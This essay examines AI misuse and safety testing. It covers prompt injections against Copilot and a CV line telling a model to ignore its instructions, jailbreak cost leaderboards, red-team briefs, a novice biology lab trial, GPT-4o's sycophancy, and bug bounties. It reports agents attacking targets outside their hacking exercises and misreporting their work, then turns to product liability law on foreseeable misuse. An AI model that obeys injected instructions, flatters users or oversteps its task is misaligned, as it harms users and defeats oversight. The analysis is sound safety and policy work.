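The misuse reading fits worst when the user is the victim. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them against the user's interests. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at the security firm Aim had found such a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions. Copilot scanned the user's email in the background, so without the user clicking on anything, it would follow the instructions, pull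 sensitive data out of internal files and hide where the instructions had come from.

Microsoft could not have solved this by enforcing its terms on the user, who had done nothing wrong. The attacker was misusing Copilot maliciously but might not have had an account to close. Companies generally treat such cases as vulnerabilities. In August 2026, Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw, which let attackers steal data through a specially written link, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). Who was affected also mattered under an earlier version of Microsoft's bug bounty rules, which typically gave no reward for prompt injections that affected only the attacker.

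Patching has limits here too, as David C, a technical director at the NCSC, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). In his example, a recruiter asks a language model to score job applications, and one candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into web forms and databases carried them out. Programmers can prevent this by making the database treat whatever people type as data. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text it is given, whether the recruiter or the candidate wrote it.

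David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and recommends limiting the damage it can do. For example, a model reading a stranger's email should have only the permissions the stranger would have. The model might still follow an injected instruction, but it couldn't open the company's files. If a business can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests, the task may not be suitable for a language model. Success then means limiting the damage rather than blocking every attack, and the people who connect a model to email and files share responsibility with those who train it.

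Long conversations are a second case that the label "attack" fits poorly, because there may be no attacker. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages it gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the company published this account after news of a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after extensive interactions with ChatGPT.

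The definition of a jailbreak does not require bad intent, so a distressed person could produce one without knowing it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) proposes dividing the work by intent, with safety dealing with unintended harm and security with deliberate attacks. This helps in choosing tools, but it would put the same weakness under safety when a distressed person ran into it and under security when an attacker exploited it. The paper acknowledges that safety flaws can become security risks, and for a safeguard that weakens over time, one repair might address both problems.

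OpenAI made the repair mostly through training. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the company taught ChatGPT to connect a request with earlier signs of danger. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the rates before and after, so it is unclear how often the model still fails. The company had earlier reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. A 95% rate can't rise by half, so the later tests must have been harder or started from a lower score.

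A user who gets past a refusal by claiming to write fiction is harder to classify. A criminal, a novelist and a person in distress who would rather talk about a character could all type the same words. Only the criminal is misusing the model maliciously. The person in distress may be lying, but does not want to hurt anyone else. If the company trained its model to accept such claims, the model worked as intended in all three cases, and the company may need a different rule.

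One option is for the model to help with the story but leave out details that would be dangerous outside it. OpenAI's "safe completions" method takes roughly this approach, training a model to give a partial or general answer when a full one could be unsafe. Earlier messages can also help. ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes about serious warning signs in previous conversations, which might help it tell a person in distress from a novelist. A criminal with a new account and a plausible plot would still be hard to detect.

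### How much effort a jailbreak takes

Tests of safeguards show how much of the problem lies in the product. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of government testing, says the institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. Still, safeguards had improved. For some kinds of request, one of two models released six months apart took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

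In January 2026, Anthropic reported that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts against one set of defences without finding a universal jailbreak. In April, AISI found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. CNAS, which describes both results, attributes the faster discoveries to a stronger attack method that AISI developed in February. The two tests involved different companies' defences, so they don't show that safeguards had become worse.

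FAR.AI, a nonprofit that Gleave leads, made a fairer comparison by running the same attacks on four leading models. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker using the nonprofit's software would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 across all the areas tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

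This is good evidence for seeing jailbreaks as weaknesses in the product. The attacks were the same, so the more than hundredfold difference must come mainly from the models and their safeguards. The maker's choices therefore affect how often even a determined attacker succeeds. Chapanis reasoned similarly about cockpit controls.

The dollar figures measure the cost of finding a jailbreak, not how often real attacks succeed, and copying a published jailbreak may cost nothing. FAR.AI also warns that a skilled attacker could do better than its software. Five days after the leaderboard appeared, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

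Some AI developers leave known weaknesses in place. FAR.AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 and reported in its *Security Stress Test* (2026) that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. A public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged.

### Whether a model can be safe by itself

AI companies reply that no general-purpose tool can withstand every determined user. Anthropic wrote that it is "probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust", and compared jailbreaks to the vulnerabilities that exist in all software. It aims to make jailbreaks narrow or resource-intensive, and to catch the rest through monitoring. FAR.AI, however, found that every weakness in its tests belonged to a known type with an existing defence, and concluded that the level of security today reflects choice rather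 than technological limits.

Anthropic can't reduce the risk of jailbreaks to zero, but the maker of Grok could still have used defences that other companies already had. A company whose model resists $14,000 worth of attacks can therefore reasonably answer that perfect safeguards are impossible, but that is a poor answer from a company whose model can be broken for $58.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that safety depends mostly on the setting in which people use a model. The model often lacks the information to judge whether a use is safe. A phishing email, for example, may only ask someone to open an attachment before a deadline. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees. Blocking every phishing email would therefore also block ordinary ones, which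 is the trade-off Hoffmann described. Similarly, most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about general biology. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where the harm happens, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

Their argument is mainly about misuse that doesn't require a jailbreak, and they call jailbreaks "potentially fixable", so it doesn't prove that companies can do nothing about jailbreaks. They also accept exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Training a model to refuse those requests makes sense. At first they included sexual images of adults made without consent, but a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person consented. A company can still refuse to make any nude images, which inconveniences honest users much less than refusing to write any emails.

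Anthropic makes a similar point about context in its guide to Fable 5's safeguards. Security professionals use the same techniques as criminals to break into systems, but with the owner's permission. The company says the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" It intends to block these requests for everyone until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. Checking who the user is may therefore be the best remedy for this weakness in the product.

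The same guide proposes scoring the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based partly on what other tools can already do. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have scored higher in December 2021, when, Anthropic assumes, no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

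This is a sensible way to decide what to repair first, since an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that offers nothing new. But the comparison includes other companies' AI models. If a rival's weakly protected model already gives attackers some ability, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in a better-protected model will seem less serious. Each company could then cite the others' models as a reason not to hurry its own repairs.

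*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not think training models to refuse is useless. The reply is more useful as a warning to companies. They can change a model, its filters and its account rules, and shouldn't use the limits of one as an excuse to neglect the others.

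Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people like the idea of a safe model partly because it would make responsibility simple. A company would be liable only if its model's safety guarantees failed. Narayanan and Kapoor would require everyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, and they think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs that AI imposes on everyone else.

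## What red teams and bug bounties are asked to look for

Measurements of jailbreaks assume that somebody is attacking the model. Red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system cause or permit harm, can also start from other users, such as a parent asking about a child's fever. A red team's brief usually names or implies who the user is. The testers choose conversations to fit that user, and they can find only the problems that those conversations bring out.

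### From the brief to the finding

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's red team (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) breaks each test into the system, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques they use, the weakness that makes the harm possible, and the impact. The actor can be a scammer or a typical chatbot user.

Three of their five case studies have an attacker. In a fourth, an average user asks an image generator for "a secretary" and "a boss" without mentioning gender. The team sent each prompt 50 times and recorded the genders in the pictures by hand. Someone looking for jailbreaks would have no reason to try this, because the request breaks no rule. In the fifth, testers played users in distress, including people who had lost a loved one or spoke of harming themselves. The form for that case still lists "Defense Evasion" as a tactic, a computer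 security term that poorly fits someone asking for help.

Bullwinkel and colleagues think the same harmful content is "probably worse" when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker deliberately elicits it. They don't explain why, but a possible reason is that an ordinary user may trust the content, while an attacker was trying to get it. The claim is much less convincing for content about weapons, because the victims are people other than the user.

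Five possible actors lead to very different tests:

| Actor in the brief | A test that follows | What it can find | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious expert | Ask the model to predict unpublished results in biology | Ability to help design new threats | Wrong answers to beginners |
| Malicious novice | Give beginners a chatbot and a laboratory | Help that makes up for missing training | Help that only an expert could use |
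| Ordinary user | Ask for pictures of a secretary and a boss | Bias in response to innocent requests | Jailbreaks |
| User in crisis | Hold a long conversation about self-harm | Replies that make the danger worse | Flattery of users who seem well |
| AI agent with no adversary | Assign office work with confusing permissions | Unauthorised purchases, leaked data | What the agent would do for a criminal |

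Testers can also score an answer differently depending on who they assume is asking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63% on a test of 60 questions about hands-on biological work. The score rises to 90% when OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, which it does to avoid underestimating what the model could tell a malicious user. When OpenAI tests harmless requests, it counts refusals against the model.

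Early briefs often did not mention any particular person or group. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six exercises that companies and others had made public. Broad aims, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones. Developers hoped that a broad brief would produce varied findings, but some testers with limited time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Specialists chose different risks and explored them in more depth. Language models used as testers relied on software trained to recognise only certain kinds of offensive reply.

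Feffer and colleagues concluded that treating red-teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater". They had only public accounts, and companies may have tested more carefully in private. Still, their examples suggest that when a brief is vague, the testers decide which actor to consider, and their decision depends partly on how much time they have.

### A trial of the malicious novice

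People often fear that a chatbot could help a malicious novice with no laboratory training make a biological weapon. Most public studies of this risk have used written tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had novices work in a real laboratory instead.

Their trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. All participants received four hours of training in using language models, then worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its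 genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

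The difference in the first row could easily be chance. The second falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance and the third meets it, although people who keep attending may differ from those who drop out. The AI group also got further through the tasks, with a larger share reaching 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes no benefit.

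The trial's main weakness was that few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help, but better evidence that it didn't turn most novices into competent technicians.

The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. This could make the results look more alarming than they should. But the models are now more than a year old, and later ones may help more. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of two funders with a seat on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

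The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These errors are reassuring to someone worried about weapons, because they hold novices back, but they are a system failure for an honest student. The trial's main measure can't distinguish a safe model from one that is just unreliable, and a company that fixed the errors for students would also remove an obstacle for attackers.

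Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. This matters for companies that use written questions to judge the risk. Astra exceeded OpenAI's warning level on three of four written tests of laboratory knowledge, so OpenAI applies stronger biological safeguards to it as a precaution. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory studies might change that conclusion. The novice described in the brief therefore affects a decision about safeguards, although there is still little evidence about real novices.

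### A failure without an attacker

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, even though no one had attacked the model or broken a rule. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early explanation of why its chatbot became sycophantic. Developers train a chatbot partly by rewarding the answers they want. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

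OpenAI's safety tests that could stop a release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". The company also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It used its tests for invented facts and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy.

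OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of ordinary users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Asking testers to consider ordinary users would therefore not have been enough unless they also looked for harms that those users might enjoy. A satisfaction rating will miss such harms or even count them as successes.

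Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let problems with personality, reliability, invented facts or deception block a launch. The programmer Simon Willison compared the company's account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug" (Willison, 2025). His comparison treats the episode as a system failure, which OpenAI could not have fixed by banning a user.

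This case is good evidence that it matters which tests can block a release, since OpenAI changed its list of those tests in response to the failure. It is weaker evidence that thinking about misuse caused the gap, because OpenAI also said that it had not made personal advice a primary focus and that people had used ChatGPT for it much less a year earlier.

### What a bounty pays for

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, and its rules serve as their brief. OpenAI has run a bounty for security flaws since April 2023 and had rewarded 409 issues by the time it launched a second programme, according to Particle News. It introduced the second programme in March 2026 to cover safety problems that don't qualify as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026).

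| What the outsider reports | How OpenAI treats it |
|---|---|
| Someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent | Eligible if it works at least half the time |
| An agent takes some other harmful action | Eligible if the harm is plausible and material |
| A user can get round a ban or fool the account checks | Eligible |
| A user can reach data or features without permission | Goes to the security bounty |
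| A jailbreak | Excluded from the public programme, though private ones cover some kinds |
| Another flaw that leads directly to harm for users | Decided case by case, if there is a specific fix |

The second row doesn't require an attacker, so OpenAI could pay for a report of an agent that causes harm by itself. The sycophantic GPT-4o would have been a harder case. It was a chatbot rather than an agent, so a report would probably have fallen under the last row. Whoever reported it would have needed to show a direct path to harm and suggest a specific fix, even though the fault was in how OpenAI trained the model. OpenAI could restore the previous version, but an outsider might not have known that an update was to blame.

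The rewards also favour some findings over others. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the public safety programme pays up to $7,500. In a private programme, OpenAI offers $50,000, up from $25,000, for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biological safeguards. Skilled testers who want to earn money therefore have good reason to imitate malicious users. The larger prize is defensible because the possible harm is much greater and such a jailbreak may take far longer to find.

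Google also excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme. Microsoft previously did not pay for most prompt injections that affected only the attacker, which makes sense if the purpose is to protect customers from other people. OpenAI has widened its rules since 2023 to cover harmful actions by agents as well as security flaws, but the rules still suit faults that outsiders can reproduce and engineers can fix.

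### Counting the tests in a system card

In a system card, a developer describes a model and reports its safety tests. Astra's card, from September 2026, can be used to count how often OpenAI assumed each kind of actor. The count below treats each numbered heading with its own results as one test, however many questions it includes. It assigns each test to whoever would cause the harm or, if nobody means harm, to the user or agent being tested. For biology, it uses the novice or expert named in OpenAI's risk levels. It covers all 34 tests in the chapters on the model's behaviour and biological testing.

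| Actor | Tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user of unstated skill | 4 | Jailbreaks, forbidden requests with images |
| Malicious novice | 4 | Questions about laboratory problems |
| Malicious expert | 6 | Predicting how proteins behave |
| Outsider who hides instructions | 1 | Prompt injection |
| Ordinary user | 2 | Health questions, factual errors |
| Teenager or user in crisis | 2 | Limits for under-18s, long conversations about self-harm |
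| AI agent with no adversary | 13 | Ignoring warnings, misreporting its work |
| More than one of these | 2 | A general set of difficult prompts, outside biology tests |

At least 15 of the tests involve a malicious person, 13 involve an agent with no adversary, and only four involve an ordinary or vulnerable user. None of the 34 headings mentions sycophancy, although the tests of long conversations include emotional reliance, which is related.

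The count is a rough guide to attention, but it is a poor measure of effort because it gives a set of 60 questions the same weight as a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks. It leaves out tests of hacking ability, which OpenAI uses to judge both what a criminal could do with the model and what the model might do without permission. It also leaves out the card's tests of whether monitors would notice misbehaviour, which would increase the agent's share.

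Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), for Claude Opus 4.1, has a different balance. Under the same rule, it has 12 headings, not counting the tests for catastrophic risks. Four involve a malicious person, three an ordinary user and three the AI's own conduct. The other two cover child safety, which could involve an abuser or a child, and the model's welfare. This comparison can't establish a trend because the companies organise their cards differently.

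Incidents have influenced some of the newer tests. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI designed a test that gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting target outside each assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55% of the time, while Astra never did.

AISI also gave Astra difficult hacking exercises, but made it look as if someone had left the internet connected by accident. Everything was simulated. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions more clearly ruled out the internet, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the setting was fake, so it might behave differently in real life. Still, both tests measured whether an agent would stay within its task,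 and someone who had seen only OpenAI's would have been too confident that Astra would. OpenAI warns that finding no attacks in its test doesn't prove that Astra would respect every limit.

### Whether a narrow scope is justified

People who defend concentrating on malicious users usually argue that testers have limited time and should start with the harms that could kill the most people. Suppose a team has one month before a release. Testing whether the model helps with weapons has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing an attack that would kill 10,000 people, so it saves ten lives on average. Testing for dangerous medical answers has a 50% chance of preventing 240 hospital stays a year, so it prevents 120 stays a year on average. If one stay in 100 ends in death, that saves 1.2 lives a year.

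On those figures, the team should probably look for weapons first. But if the chance of preventing the attack is 1 in 100,000, the weapons work saves only a tenth of a life on average, and the medical work is clearly better. Nobody knows the true chance. Trials like that of Hong and colleagues can help narrow it down, but each takes months and tests models that companies soon replace.

The repetitive findings in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied also support giving red teams a narrow brief that names a particular harm. Such a brief doesn't have to assume a malicious user. "Find replies that encourage a lonely person to drop their friends" is as specific as "find instructions for a weapon", and a team could test for it just as deliberately.

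The GPT-4o update is the clearest evidence against setting priorities by severity alone. Its fault would never have met a threshold of thousands of deaths, but it reached ChatGPT's users within days, and OpenAI judged it serious enough to withdraw the update. Tests without an attacker have found other problems before they spread. For example, OpenAI found that in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

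Automation has also weakened the argument from limited time. Microsoft's team uses its own software, PyRIT, to generate attacks and score the replies, and OpenAI uses AI attackers to look for jailbreaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that automatic scoring works well for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but is less reliable in medicine and other specialised subjects. They also think people have to judge how a reply might affect someone emotionally. If software takes over more of the search for jailbreaks, testers could spend the saved hours playing users who are lonely, ill or distressed.

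## How product liability law treats foreseeable misuse

When a company decides which users its testers should imitate, it predicts how people will use the product. American courts judge such predictions after an injury, when the victim sues and the maker replies that somebody misused the product. The maker usually means that somebody broke a rule, such as by ignoring a label or driving too fast. This defense is strongest when the maker could not reasonably have expected the misuse.

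### Three kinds of defect

State courts make most American product liability law, and they often borrow from the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises the law. The Second Restatement's section on defective products dates from 1965, and the Third Restatement's volume on the subject from 1998. Neither binds a court that has not adopted it. Steenson (1998), in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*, sets out the Third Restatement's three kinds of defect, to which the table adds examples:

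| Kind of defect | Test | A saw | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The product departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was | One saw leaves the factory with a cracked blade | One customer's copy has a corrupted file |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced foreseeable risks, and without it the product is not reasonably safe | Every saw has a guard that falls off | Every copy has the same weak safeguard |
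| Warnings | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced foreseeable risks, and without them the product is not reasonably safe | The manual leaves out a hidden danger | The company does not mention that the chatbot invents medical facts |

Misuse matters most in claims about design and warnings, because the legal tests for both depend on which risks the maker could foresee. Copies of an AI model are normally identical, so most claims about a model would probably concern its design or warnings.

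Courts have two main ways of judging a design. Under the older test, a design is defective if the product was more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. The Second Restatement's comments, quoted by the New Mexico Court of Appeals in *Tenney v. Seven-Up Co* (1978), explain that good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous merely because it makes some people drunk, but whiskey containing fuel oil may be. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted this test in favour of risk-utility, which compares the benefits of a safer design with its costs. In one version of risk-utility, quoted in jury instructions from New Jersey Courts, the question is whether the maker's failure to adopt a particular feature was "on balance, right or wrong".

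### Where misuse enters a case

Misuse can come up at three points in a lawsuit, as In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* explains. The maker can argue that the product was not defective because it was safe for every use the maker should have expected. It can also argue that the misuse, not a defect, caused the injury. If either argument succeeds, the maker usually pays nothing. Finally, it can accept some responsibility and ask the jury to reduce the award because the victim was also at fault.

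In the United States, unforeseeable misuse that causes the injury completely bars recovery, according to a practice guide in *Product Liability and Safety* (Keenan, Graham and Berglund, 2026). But carelessness alone is not necessarily misuse. In *Findlay v. Copeland Lumber Company*, a case about a ladder, the court explained that "abnormal" use does not include every instance of negligence, however slight.

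### From intended use to foreseeable use

In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), the Seventh Circuit ruled that a car's intended purpose "does not include its participation in collisions with other objects", even if the maker could foresee collisions. Roy Evans was killed when another car hit his Chevrolet station wagon from the left and its side collapsed. His widow argued that General Motors should have built the frame with side rails, as a rival did. The court upheld the dismissal of her suit before trial. The judges added that General Motors also knew people might drive into water, but nobody had suggested that it fit cars with pontoons.

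One judge, Roger Kiley, dissented. He wanted cars to give reasonable protection in foreseeable accidents that a careful driver can't avoid, and pointed out that more than 45,000 Americans a year were dying in traffic. He also noted that an advertisement for the 1959 Oldsmobile, another General Motors car, promoted its side rails as protection against side impacts.

Two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), another federal court, the Eighth Circuit, rejected the majority's reasoning. Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision drove the steering mechanism into his head. The car's solid steering shaft ran from less than three inches in front of the front tyres to directly in front of the driver. General Motors again argued that crashing is not an intended use of a car. The judges called this reading of "intended use" "much too narrow and unrealistic",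 and cited an estimate that between a quarter and two thirds of all cars are eventually in an accident that injures or kills someone. They considered collisions foreseeable "with or without fault of the user", so the company had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries.

This duty had limits. The judges did not require a crash-proof car, or "one that floats on water". They also held that a maker is liable only for the injury its design adds. If a crash would have caused $30,000 of injuries in a well-designed car but caused $200,000 in this one, the maker would owe $170,000. An AI developer might make a similar argument when a criminal could have got most of the same help from a search engine. The judges did not decide that the Corvair was defective, but sent the case back so that Larsen could try to prove it.

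Jessee Huff died of burns after his truck hit an overpass support and its fuel tank ruptured. In *Huff v. White Motor Corp* (1977), the Seventh Circuit wrote that the facts were not significantly different from those in Evans's case, and that following its old decision would have meant ruling against Huff's widow. But most courts had by then adopted the Eighth Circuit's approach, and the Seventh Circuit abandoned its own.

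This is unusually good evidence that a classification can change a decision, because the same court considered similar facts under both rules. It's harder to tell how much the new rule improved cars, because a vehicle safety law Congress passed in 1966 had already given manufacturers another reason to redesign them.

The Fifth Circuit's *Lebouef v. the Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company* (1980) is a clearer test of misuse than these appeals, in which neither Evans nor Larsen was accused of misusing his car. Shelby Leleux had been drinking all night when he drove his new Mercury Cougar down a Louisiana back road at more than 100 miles an hour. The tread came off a rear tyre, and the crash killed him and seriously injured his passenger. Ford had sold the car with a 425-horsepower engine and tyres that Goodyear had designed and tested for a maximum safe speed of about 85 miles an hour. The owner's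 manual said that continuous driving above 90 required high-speed tyres, but not whether the car already had them.

Ford argued that speeding was misuse, and illegal too. The judges replied that it would be "blinking reality" to hold that Ford could not have expected buyers of such a car to break speed limits. The car's power was part of its appeal to young drivers, and Ford had no doubt used that appeal in its marketing. Leleux must have known that speeding was dangerous, but it was not obvious that his tyres would come apart. The judges upheld the ruling against Ford, as well as the trial judge's finding that Leleux's drinking had not contributed to the accident.

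By this reasoning, an AI company couldn't make a use unforeseeable just by banning it in its terms or pointing out that it was a crime. Fraud with chatbots is easy to foresee, since OpenAI itself has published reports about it. The dispute would then be about what the company should reasonably have done.

### What a warning is worth

The Second Restatement excused sellers from harm caused by "abnormal handling". Its comment h gives the examples of someone who knocks a bottle against a radiator to remove the cap and a child who gets sick from eating too much candy. But under the same comment, quoted in *Center Chemical Co. v. Parzini*, a seller that has reason to anticipate danger from a particular use may have to warn of it, and a product sold without that warning is defective.

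Comment j allowed makers to assume that people would read and follow a warning, and a product that was safe when used as directed was not considered defective. The Third Restatement rejects this approach. Its comment l explains that users may not see a warning, may not be paying attention or may have too little reason to follow it, so a warning is not enough when the maker can reasonably design out the danger. A warning may be enough when no reasonable safer design exists. According to In Compliance Magazine, the Third Restatement's comments also allow liability for foreseeable "product misuse, alteration, and modification".

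Roberto Martinez was inflating a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim when it exploded. The tyre had a prominent label warning against this, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air. Martinez thought the rim was 16 inches because he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off it. At a hearing, the manufacturer's lawyer called mounting the tyre on that rim "an obvious misuse of the tire", according to a transcript from Texas Courts.

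Martinez's family argued that the manufacturer, Uniroyal Goodrich, should have used a stronger bead, the ring of wire that holds a tyre to its rim. They did not complain about the warning label. An expert testified that Goodyear had begun using a stronger bead in some light truck tyres in 1977, and that Goodrich began doing so in 1991, a year after it made this tyre. The jury placed all the responsibility on Goodrich. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court upheld the finding that the tyre was defective and treated the warning as one factor for a jury to consider.

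The case also shows that a company can respond to repeated misuse without redesigning its product. In 1976, B.F. Goodrich, which later merged with Uniroyal, tested the effects of mounting a tyre on the wrong rim. The stated purpose was to develop evidence "for use in lawsuits involving broken beads". One document isn't enough to show why the company kept the old bead, but by then it plainly knew that people made this mistake.

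By contrast, Wilson Hood lost his case against the saw maker Ryobi in a 1999 decision under Maryland law, reprinted in the Open Casebook's *Products Liability*. Hood had unscrewed the guards from his new saw because they got in the way of a cut, then carried on without them. About twenty minutes later, the blade flew off, cutting off part of his thumb and gashing his leg. The saw and its manual had at least seven warnings against removing the guards. Hood had read most of them, but he thought the guards only kept fingers and clothing away from the blade.

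The difference is partly due to state law, since Maryland courts still relied on comment j. The facts also differed, as Martinez misjudged a rim while Hood deliberately took the saw apart. Hood could cite one similar accident, about fifteen years earlier, whereas Goodrich had faced 34 other lawsuits over mismatched tyres.

A chatbot's terms of use resemble these warnings. Under the Texas approach, banning harmful requests would not by itself excuse a weak safeguard if a reasonable alternative existed. FAR.AI found that the same attacks cost $58 against one model and more than $14,000 against others. That comparison could therefore help someone suing the maker of the weaker model, much as Goodyear's bead helped Martinez. Under the Maryland approach, the company would be more likely to win, especially against a user who had worked hard to get around the safeguards.

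Ryobi's defence also suggests a distinction between two ways of defeating a model's safeguards. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it to stop refusing requests has altered the product, as Hood did, while someone who types a jailbreak has exploited a gap in the safeguards without altering the model. A court need not accept this comparison, but it gives the makers of open-weight models a defence that other developers would struggle to use.

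### What happens when nobody counts the misuse

In a footnote to Larsen's case, the Eighth Circuit described negligence as a comparison between the likelihood and gravity of a harm and the burden of preventing it. A risk-utility calculation can use the same ingredients. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 misuses a product, and each case costs $500,000. The expected harm per user is

1/10,000 × $500,000 = $50

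A safeguard that prevents 40% of these cases saves $20 per user. If it costs $5, each user is on average $15 better off with it, and a product without it is probably defective. If a judge rules the misuse unforeseeable, however, the same safeguard appears to save nothing:

| Situation | Cost per user | Counted saving per user | How the safeguard looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The misuse is foreseeable | $5 | $20 | Worth $15 |
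| The misuse is unforeseeable | $5 | $0 | A waste of $5 |
| The misuse is foreseeable, but the safeguard also gets in honest users' way, at a cost of $16 each | $21 | $20 | A loss of $1 |

The first two rows describe the same product and injuries. The safeguard would be worth its $5 if more than 1 in 40,000 users misused the product, so the ruling can reverse the answer even when misuse is common. The last row gives the better reason for a maker to refuse a safeguard. Filters that block honest requests have this kind of drawback.

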